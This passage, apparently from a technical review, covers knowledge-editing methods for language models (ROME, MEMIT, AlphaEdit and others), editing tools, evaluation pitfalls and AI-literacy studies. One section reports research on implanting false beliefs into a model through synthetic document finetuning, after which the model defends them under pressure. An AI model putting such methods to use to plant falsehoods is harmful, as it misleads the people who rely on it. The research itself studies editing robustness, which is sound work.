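PatchLens users showed a similar mismatch. They answered 57% of the questions correctly, against 67% for Transformer Explainer users, but rated their understanding slightly higher. Their ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics. This result needs some caution because it treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as equivalent to 50% correct, and because 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on every topic. Still, misplaced confidence would be a serious problem in an editing tool, because a user who misreads the display may change the wrong thing.

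Researchers encountered this problem earlier with saliency maps, which highlight the words or pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, a history that Lincroft and colleagues review. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some of these maps looked much the same whether or not the model had learned anything. Schuff and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary users systematically misread highlighted text, taking the highlighted parts for causes even where the model did not rely on them. Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 that even data scientists trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and applied it to questions it couldn't answer.

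Patching has an advantage over a saliency map because the user changes something and sees the effect. A single successful patch is still easy to over-interpret. PatchLens includes explanations of what each technique can and cannot show, but Lincroft and colleagues concede that it only partly succeeds in showing those limits where the user reads the result.

### Judging answers better

None of the experiments so far tested whether looking inside a model makes people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The closest evidence comes from lessons that explain language models in words, without showing activations, and the results conflict.

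Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. Seventeen read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 spent about four minutes reading a longer text that also explained next-word prediction, gave advice on prompts and showed examples of ChatGPT's mistakes. All the students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each shown with a suggestion from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

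Students could have spotted the mistakes. In one puzzle, four children are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but at one point ChatGPT's working gave one child's age as 6, and 21 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions on average, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

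These figures imply that readers of the longer text made the right decision about 57% of the time and the others about 63%. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at deciding when to be. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, so a survey alone would have made the text look like a success. With only 36 students, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in how often students accepted wrong answers.

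General warnings had a similar effect in another study. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that its researchers Peters and Scharlau gave people image-classification tasks with AI advice that got worse over time. Encouraging scepticism tended to worsen participants' performance. The tasks used geometric shapes rather than text, so the result only indirectly supports Puppart and Aru's.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why they fail. There they also practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the reply and revising the prompt. For the test, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with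 a suggested prompt, and the pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information.

Pupils from the workshop used 52% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 67% in the comparison group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. They also judged more accurately whether a reply was correct, and their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

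These two experiments disagree less than they appear to. Puppart and Aru measured whether students caught a wrong answer, while Clerc and colleagues mostly measured whether pupils noticed an incomplete request and asked again, and deliberately left out checking facts against other sources. The French pupils had also practiced the habits that the researchers later measured, while the Estonian students had only read about them. Practice is the most likely explanation for the different results, but the workshop also explained how models work, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

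Other research also points towards training the specific behaviour. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Vu, Cummings and Park (2026) in which students who used ChatGPT for educational tasks checked its answers more after inoculation training, which prepares people for the misleading material they are likely to meet. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines a different weakness, a chatbot's tendency to repeat its user's mistakes as advice. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to copy a user's incorrect ranking, but users' errors still appeared in its advice.

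Learning how a language model works may help people resist persuasion less than one would hope. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants scored higher than a control group on an AI-literacy questionnaire, including the items on AI concepts, but not significantly higher on the items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence on them. Questionnaire answers do not establish how participants would respond to a persuasive chatbot.

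A direct test of PatchLens would give its users a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers some weeks after they used it, and count how many of each they accepted. Lincroft and colleagues, like Cho and colleagues, tested people immediately after a single session. Those people then went back to ordinary chatbots, which have no grid to click on and add standing instructions and retrieved documents to the user's message.

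## How one fact is rewritten in a model's weights

Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, unlike dragging a cell in PatchLens. The user fills in three fields: a subject (such as "Elon Musk"), a relation (such as "{} was born in", where the brackets mark the subject's place), and a new answer (such as "Germany"). Software then calculates which weights to change and by how much.

Many current methods are based on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside their experiments on where GPT-2 XL stores facts. ROME is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, but they still follow its basic steps.

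### From the form to a key and a value

The feedforward step in each layer uses two matrices, which are grids of weights. The first helps produce a long list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the step's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table. Its input is a key, k, which represents the subject, and its output is a value, v, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To write a new fact, ROME changes W so that the subject's key produces a different value.

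The method first needs a layer to edit. Each model usually has a preset layer, such as layer 6 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights.

To find the key, the software puts short random texts (50 in the original version) before the subject's name and runs each combination through the model. It records the key at the last token of the name each time and averages the results. This makes the edit depend less on the words before the name.

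The value is harder to find, because nobody knows in advance which numbers represent "born in Germany". The software replaces the feedforward output at the name's last token with trial numbers and adjusts them in small steps until the model gives the new answer. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Elon Musk is a", to limit changes to what else the model recalls about him. The weights do not change during this search.

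### Changing the matrix

ROME then adds a grid of numbers, Δ, to W:

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the matrix before the edit, and k is the subject's key.
- Wk is the value that the key produces now, v is the value it should produce, and v − Wk is the difference between them.
- C is a table that records how strongly keys use each direction, and which directions they use together. The software estimates it once from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
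- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a grid, and a row times a column gives a single number.

A small example with two-number lists shows how the formula works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and let k = (2, 1) and v = (0, 3). The old value Wk is (2, 1), so the difference is (−2, 2). The denominator is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Dividing the matrix in the numerator by 5 gives a Δ with rows (−0.8, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.4), so the edited matrix has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (0.8, 1.4).

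| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited subject | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | 100% |
| (2, 0), a similar subject | (2, 0) | (0.4, 1.6) | 80% |
| (1, −2), at right angles to the edited key | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | 0% |

The edit succeeds, and the key at right angles still produces the same value as before. But a subject with a similar key also gets most of the change, even though nobody requested it for that subject. For any other key q, the share of the change applied to its value is (C⁻¹k)ᵀq divided by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

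C is meant to limit this spillover. Suppose the Wikipedia sample shows that keys use the first number much more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The similar key (2, 0) then gets 50% of the change instead of 80%. However, (1, −2), which was previously unaffected, now gets −75%, a change in the opposite direction. C reduces the change along the directions that keys use most and increases it along rarer ones. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to avoid overlap, but the weight matrix also has to handle far more subjects.

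To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a harder test because the model initially assigns them a low probability. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

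These scores compare only two answers, so an edit can count as a success even if the model outputs a third. Fifteen volunteers found the edited models' text more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from a more conventional retraining method. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark.

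### Editing many facts at once

ROME was designed to change one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the differences between the wanted and current values in a matrix R, then solves for all of them together:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In MEMIT's formula, C also includes a setting for how much weight the old facts get. ROME makes the edited key produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. In the toy example, MEMIT's formula would make only five sixths of the intended change. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (layers 3 through 8 in GPT-J) so that no single matrix has to change much.

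After MEMIT wrote 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the rewordings. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it did so for 21.0% and 19.6%. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after the MEMIT edits and 0.9% after the ROME edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to replace the compromise with a guarantee that protected keys keep their values. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which those keys have almost no component. They then multiply Δ by a projection matrix P, which confines the edit to these directions, so a protected key k₀ gives the same value as before: (W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀.

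In the toy example, protecting (2, 0) means the edit can use only the second number of each key. Leaving aside a further term that keeps changes small, Δ then has the rows (0, −2) and (0, 2). The edited key still produces (0, 3), and (2, 0) is unaffected. But the unprotected key (1, −2) gets twice the intended change, in reverse. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and the edit may disturb other keys more than it would without protection. The guarantee is also approximate in practice, because real keys use every direction a little and the software has to treat small amounts as zero.

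After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 8B in successive batches, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The model's score for preserving facts about similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* confirmed these success rates but reported poor results on two other small models. AlphaEdit hardly changed the success rate on Phi-3 and reached only 45% on Gemma-2, possibly because these models arrange or rescale their feedforward steps differently. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, which the success rate does not measure, and the researchers could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused it.

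Newer methods keep the same plan and try to make each edit interfere less with everything else. One of them, *FisherEdit* (2026), reports average scores 1.1 to 2.4 points above AlphaEdit's on three models, mostly from better handling of rewordings and similar subjects, since both methods nearly always succeed on the edited prompt itself. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, change an earlier step, the search for the new value. Their method, STO, penalises every number that the search moves away from its old setting, so each edit changes only the few numbers it needs. They show that the overlap between two edits equals the similarity of their value changes multiplied by a similarity based on their keys, so edits whose value changes have nothing in common do not overlap, even when their subjects are alike.

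One test compared STO with older methods by making 2,000 CounterFact edits at once to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to write the new answer itself, which is a stricter requirement than in most earlier work. EAMET, in the table, is another method from 2026.

| Method | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to a rewording | Same top word as before on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
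| MEMIT | 92.3% | 70.4% | 41.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.6% | 69.8% | 38.2% |
| EAMET | 92.0% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| STO | 99.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

STO disturbs unrelated prompts far less than the others, but even with STO the model fails on more than a quarter of rewordings. AlphaEdit's large lead over MEMIT also disappears, probably because this test made all the edits in one batch or used a different model. A published ranking would therefore be little help to a non-expert choosing from a menu of methods. The comparison covers only models of up to seven billion weights, and Chen, Deng and colleagues have no results above 14 billion, so these results provide little evidence about the models behind today's leading chatbots.

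### Methods that leave the weights alone

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts editing methods into four families. Two change the weights: the ROME family, and methods that train a second network to predict the right change. The other two leave the original weights unchanged. One adds new weights to hold the new facts, and the other keeps the facts in an outside store, where software looks up the relevant entry when a question arrives. Ren and colleagues found that a simple lookup of this kind did better than every weight-editing method they tried, in every condition they tested. Someone who only wants a correct answer may therefore have no reason to edit the weights.

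A method called REMEDI changes activations instead, and it is the closest of these methods to ordinary typing. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, designed it to take a plain phrase such as "plays the oboe" and apply it to a name in a text. The model processes the phrase, and the software averages the resulting activations into one list, a. It then replaces the activation h at the name with

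z = h + Ma + b

where M is a matrix and b a list of numbers. The researchers train M and b once for each model, on several thousand examples, and can then use them with new phrases and names. Given "John went to work at" and the oboe phrase, the edit makes "the concert hall" a more probable continuation.

In one test, GPT-J read a sentence from a person's biography and had to rank 28 occupations. It put the right one first 55% of the time, and 71% of the time when REMEDI also added the content of that sentence to the person's name. For example, one woman specialised in children's injuries and limb reconstruction, and the model called her a physical therapist before the edit and a surgeon after it. When the model saw only the name, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5% to 66%.

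Like steering, a REMEDI edit lasts only while the software applies it, and the software has to find the right name in every new text. These results come from a small model that often failed to use information in its prompt, so REMEDI might improve a newer model less.

### Changing Elon Musk's birthplace in KnowledgeDebugger

KnowledgeDebugger, which researchers at Heidelberg University released in July 2026, puts several weight-editing methods behind a graphical interface. It extends LM-Debugger, a 2022 tool by Mor Geva and colleagues. LM-Debugger shows the ten highest-scoring words before and after each layer's feedforward step, in the style of the logit lens. It also lists the ten columns of W that contribute most at each layer, along with the words each column promotes. Users can search for columns by keyword and switch one off or turn it up to the highest level in its layer. These changes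 act while the model writes and leave the weights unchanged.

KnowledgeDebugger keeps these functions and adds seven methods from EasyEdit, a widely used editing library. The user types a prompt and presses "Trace" to see the layers or "Generate" to see the next tokens. To make an edit, the user fills in a method's form and adds the edit to a queue. Users can drag edits to reorder them, switch each one on or off, and save the whole set-up to a file to share. The interface therefore has much of what Shneiderman asked for, including visible objects and reversible actions.

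The tool is demonstrated with worked cases instead of a user study. The first uses the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", which the unedited model continues with "South Africa". In the layer display, the first related word, "Cape", enters the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reaches first place at layer 42.

The user then enters "Germany" as the new answer in a ROME form, leaves the layer at EasyEdit's preset of 17, and turns on the edit. The model now answers "Germany", which already ranks first at layer 24. *KnowledgeDebugger* contrasts this with layer 39 and concludes that the model processes the inserted fact differently from one learned in training. The gap is even wider between the layers where each answer reaches first place, 24 and 42.

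ROME's calculation gives reason to expect an early answer, because the search for v favors numbers that make "Germany" probable and does not require the word to emerge at the usual depth. This is only one example, and a logit lens can miss information in earlier layers, so the result is suggestive at most. Still, an ordinary chat window would have shown only the word "Germany", and the edit would have looked like a complete success. The layer display gives the user a reason to investigate further before relying on the edit.

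### An edit that breaks the model

A single ROME edit can also ruin a model. The usual warning sign is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(i))

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before reading it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

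KnowledgeDebugger's second case compares three false edits to GPT-2 XL:

- "Sri Lanka is located to the south of", with the new answer "Australia"
- "The capital of Germany is", with the new answer "Paris"
- "China is located on the continent of", with the new answer "Antarctica"

The first two forms leave the model's other abilities roughly unchanged, at least as measured by perplexity. The third multiplies perplexity by 50, even though it looks as harmless to a user as the other two.

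*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) had already found such collapses in three models, mostly when the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. "China" fits that description. "Sri Lanka" comes first but is more than one token, and "Germany" is a single token but comes in the middle of its sentence.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) traced the cause to an inconsistency in how ROME's code computes the denominator of its formula. The formula uses the same key throughout, but the code combined the averaged key, taken from texts with random words before the subject, with a key taken from the subject alone. The two are normally similar. But GPT-2 XL's activations at the first token of a text are unlike those at any other position, so the two keys can differ greatly when a one-token subject starts the prompt.

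In the toy example, suppose the averaged key is (2, 1) but the bare key is (1, −1.9). Multiplying them gives 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 instead of the correct 5, so the software makes the change 50 times too large. In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues measured an average of 0.04 for this value in the collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from about 69 to 26,000.

Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse, but only 5% of the troublesome edits to GPT-2 XL then produced the new answer, because the test prompts still began with the bare subject. When Yang and colleagues also put random text in front of the test prompts, all the edits worked on the original wording, but only 17% worked on rewordings. Someone who edited the fact about China would have to remember to type something before "China" to get the new answer.

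*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently proposed a similar repair, which KnowledgeDebugger offers as a method called R-ROME. With R-ROME, perplexity and the other warning signs return to normal for the China edit. Several newer models, including Llama 3, avoid this failure because their software automatically puts a start marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. The collapse is therefore largely solved, but solving it required researchers who could read the code. A non-expert using the original version could have seen that something had gone wrong, but not why.

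### Whether finding a fact helps to change it

KnowledgeDebugger can also run causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore test with which Meng and colleagues looked for facts in GPT-2 XL. It seems natural to find the layer that stores a fact and then edit that layer. In the tool's third case, though, the result depends on the wording:

| Prompt about the Eiffel Tower | Layer with the strongest trace |
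|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Tracing pointed to layer 18 for one wording about the Space Needle in Seattle and layer 14 for another. Both layers are in the same broad region, so tracing is not random, but a user who has to enter one layer in the form gets a different layer depending on the wording.

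In a larger study, *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found similar instability at a finer scale. They looked for the individual units in the feedforward steps that seemed responsible for each fact. For 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8B, all three of their search methods found largely different units when the fact was reworded. When the researchers erased such a fact by switching off the units found with one wording, the erasure carried over to other wordings only 4% of the time. Switching off the units for all the wordings raised this to 40%, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity.

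Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps to choose which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, traced each one, and then edited each with ROME at nine different layers. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, so edits did not work better where the trace was strong. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

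The 94.7% needs careful interpretation. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that layer's poor result. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored rewordings and similar subjects instead, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to matter more. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

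Meng and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. Their edits carried over best to rewordings when made at the middle layers, near the layers identified by tracing. Both results can be true because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing helped researchers find that the middle feedforward steps and the last token of the subject are generally good places to edit, but it does not show which layer a particular fact needs, such as layer 7 for Musk's birthplace or layer 16 for the Eiffel Tower.

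Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits the backup sequences of layers that Hochman and colleagues found. If Hase and colleagues are right, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The experiments used short English prompts and models of at most six billion weights, so larger models could differ.

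Researchers often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, uses EasyEdit's preset layer for ROME. The Musk edit also used the preset layer, although a trace pointed to layer 7, and editing there gave similar results. Non-experts can therefore skip this difficult step too. But a coloured map of where a fact seems to be stored also seems to show users where to edit, and they cannot tell from the map that it is a poor guide.

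### What the tool leaves to its user

KnowledgeDebugger removes the need to write code for each edit, but people still have to make most of the decisions. Someone has to select a model by pointing the software to a configuration file, and several presets are supplied. The user then decides how to split a fact into subject, relation and answer, and how to word the prompt. The China edit shows that the wording can determine whether the model still works afterward. The user also picks a method, accepts or changes the layer, and sets the order of the edits.

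The tool displays the size of each change and the denominator in ROME's formula, both of which should be around 10 for a normal edit to GPT-2 XL. A user who doesn't know this would see two unexplained numbers. Perplexity is easier to use because a user can compare it before and after the edit, but it measures general damage to the model, not whether a particular fact is right.

The user must also supply the test questions. "Generate" continues only the prompt in the box, so after the Musk edit it shows that the model completes that sentence with "Germany", but not whether the model now also gives Musk a different nationality or first language.

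## What else changes when a fact is edited

The edit that changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany might also have changed other people's birthplaces. Researchers check for such side effects by asking the edited model several more sets of questions.

### The standard measures

Most studies report four kinds of score, usually as the share of test questions the model gets right. The examples below suppose that someone has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

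| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edited prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should give "Rome" | Whether the edit affects anything beyond that sentence |
| Success on rewordings | "Where do I go to see the Eiffel Tower?" should give "Rome" | Consequences, such as the tower's country |
| Neighbouring facts | "The Louvre is in the city of" should still give "Paris" | Every fact that nobody put on the test list |
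| General ability | Scores on tests of grammar, general knowledge or maths should stay the same | Damage to a few particular facts |

The names of these measures vary. Ren and colleagues use "locality" for the score on facts that should stay the same. *KnowledgeDebugger* calls that score "specificity" and uses "locality" for keeping the edit to a small part of the weights. A user who saw a locality score of 95% on a dashboard would have to find out which meaning applied. Ren and colleagues also report a fifth score, portability, which measures whether the model applies the new fact to related questions. Many studies leave it out.

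### How a test can give the answer away

Even the score on the edited prompt can be much too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. For the questions a model got wrong, they used editing methods to insert the right answers, starting from the unedited model each time. Averaged over six methods, the edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly, while earlier studies typically reported success rates of about 96%.

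One cause is a testing practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", and each name is a single token. The test first gives the model the question and checks whether the next token is "Horacio". It then gives the model the question followed by "Horacio", whatever the model wrote, and checks for "Coppola". A model that began with "Walter" can therefore still score 50%. In ordinary use, the model would have to continue from "Walter" and would probably never reach "Coppola".

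The gap between accuracy under teacher forcing and accuracy in free generation grows with the length of the answer. A model that predicts each token correctly 90% of the time, when given the correct earlier tokens, scores 90% on average under teacher forcing. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of generating a four-token answer correctly on its own.

The same tests usually cut the model's answer to the length of the correct one and ignore the rest. When the expected answer was "April 1st", one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct when cut to two words.

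Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, correct earlier tokens supplied, answer cut to the right length | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary task instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
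| A second model judges the whole answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing accounts for 8 to 12 points here, and cutting off the answer accounts for 18 to 23. When the models could continue past the cutoff, they often repeated the right answer or added something irrelevant or false. A user might tolerate the repetition but not the false additions.

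Scores varied widely between methods around the 38.5% average. GRACE and WISE, which store new facts in added components, scored 1.2% and 21.6%, while the four methods that change the existing weights averaged 52%. The new questions explain little of the drop, since average scores over several models also fell on two older sets of questions when Yang and colleagues switched to the realistic test, from about 96% to 44% on one set and 56% on the other.

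Automatic scoring can also err in the other direction, by marking an output as wrong when it contains the right answer. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) consulted four experts while designing *KEditVis*, a visual editing tool, and heard that this sometimes happens.

### Consequences that do not follow

When Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, the league he plays in also changes, and probably the country he lives in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test for such consequences, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took 2,000 recently recorded facts, invented false replacements for 2,000 others, and generated about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

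One example gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. After this edit, the model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe's occupation when someone asks what Prince's siblings do for a living. It should name Carminowe as his brother even when the question calls Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records" or "Prince Roger Nelson". It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister, and its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

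Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could recall before the edit. Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. They handled other names for the subject well but logical consequences badly, especially for famous subjects, which have more related facts to update.

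Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". For famous subjects, LLaMA 7B then got 57% of the logical consequences right, compared with 22% after ROME edits.

In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits, LLaMA gave its old answer in only about a fifth of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, with phrases such as "a mystery", and wrote something false or unrelated in the rest. A person who checked an edit by looking for the old answer would therefore miss most of the failures.

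RippleEdits is now old, and Cohen and colleagues edited models with at most 20 billion parameters. Larger models did better in their tests, so today's models may handle the consequences of an edit better still. But newer methods have not solved the problem on small models. After a long series of AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues measured 69.5% success on the edited prompts and 8.6% portability.

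### Facts that change by mistake

An edit can also change answers that it should leave alone. ROME edits affect other subjects whose keys are similar to the edited subject's. Other facts about the edited subject are at even greater risk, because the model retrieves the new value for every question that contains the subject's name.

On the RippleEdits benchmark, LLaMA 7B correctly answered only 21% of questions about famous subjects' unaffected facts after ROME edits to those subjects, although it had answered all of them correctly before. With the "Imagine that" prompt instead of ROME, it answered 78% correctly.

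In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that all nine editing methods they tried failed on negated prompts, on all four sets of facts. For example, after they changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When they instead inserted the statement that her native language is *not* English, the models again tended to answer "English".

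Liu and colleagues suspect that such edits link a name to an answer largely regardless of the words between them. All the methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. That is an ordinary question, whereas a sentence that breaks off after "is not" is an odd prompt that models could fail on for other reasons. Standard tests miss this weakness because they rarely include questions about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong.

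A single edit seems to leave facts about unrelated subjects unchanged. Yang and colleagues found consistently good results for such facts, using questions such as when London's clock tower was built. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to similarity in how the model represents facts internally. This can differ from what people consider related, so they cannot easily guess which other facts an edit is more likely to change.

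Scores for such facts also need a baseline. Ren and colleagues reported a locality of 8% after a series of AlphaEdit edits to a DeepSeek model, but the unedited model had scored 15.5% on the same questions. The edits roughly halved a score that was already low.

### Reasoning that returns to the old fact

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the old fact more chances to reappear. When Ren and colleagues edited single facts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, it gave the new answer 43% of the time after AlphaEdit edits and 36% after ROME edits. When software instead looked up the new fact and added it to the prompt, the model answered correctly 85% of the time.

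In their examples of failed weight edits, the model often produced the right next token but then reasoned from the old fact, which undermined the edit. In other cases it invented a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning consistent. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar conflict in models that reason about pictures, which reject an inserted fact in their written reasoning because the picture contradicts it. A test with teacher forcing can't detect these failures because the model never generates its own reasoning.

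The problem may depend on where the new fact is stored. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts updates into a separate memory that the model uses as it generates text. In tests based on 3,000 cases, models could use the updated facts in step-by-step reasoning, including on questions that linked four facts. After 2,000 edits, methods that performed about equally well on the edited prompts still differed in how well the models recalled the facts when the prompts were reworded.

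### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A more demanding test is whether a model treats an inserted fact like the rest of what it knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

- a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that they tried for each fact
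- AlphaEdit, applied to a list of short statements that together described the false fact
- synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume the fact is true, and the edited model trains on them

One false fact that Slocum and colleagues tried to teach a model was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate its maintenance budget. When they taught false facts through prompting or training on documents, the model usually applied them in tasks like these. AlphaEdit often conveyed one aspect of a fact but left the model's answers inconsistent.

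The researchers then told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes argued back. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference to facts implanted through this training.

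Document training worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A standard probe for truth classified most document-trained falsehoods as true, but a stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods, caught all except the most plausible.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is meant for single short facts. Even so, someone correcting a model usually wants the correction to show up in recipes and code as well as in quiz answers. Only document training achieved that and also withstood pressure. But document training is far from quick or reversible. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each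 synthetic document, the model tended to mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. A deep edit is also a problem if the editor is mistaken, because the model will defend the error.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

An editing tool in regular use would make many edits to the same model, one after another. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections this way, and afterwards the models gave the new answer to only 9.3% of the edited questions, averaged over all methods and models. One method, a form of ordinary retraining, reached 40.5% and accounted for most of that average. With another method, GRACE, the models kept all their unrelated answers but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time, so a perfect score for unrelated facts can mean that an edit had little effect.

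Later edits also damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches of 20, the first batch worked well initially but got much worse as they added the others.

The same edits do less harm when software makes them all at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, report that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits made one at a time, while editing in a single batch still worked at 10,000. They trace the difference to how large the edited weights can become. If ‖W₀‖ is the overall size of the weight matrix before editing and t is the number of edits, the upper limits on its size are:

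- ‖W₀‖ + a·t when each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in MEMIT
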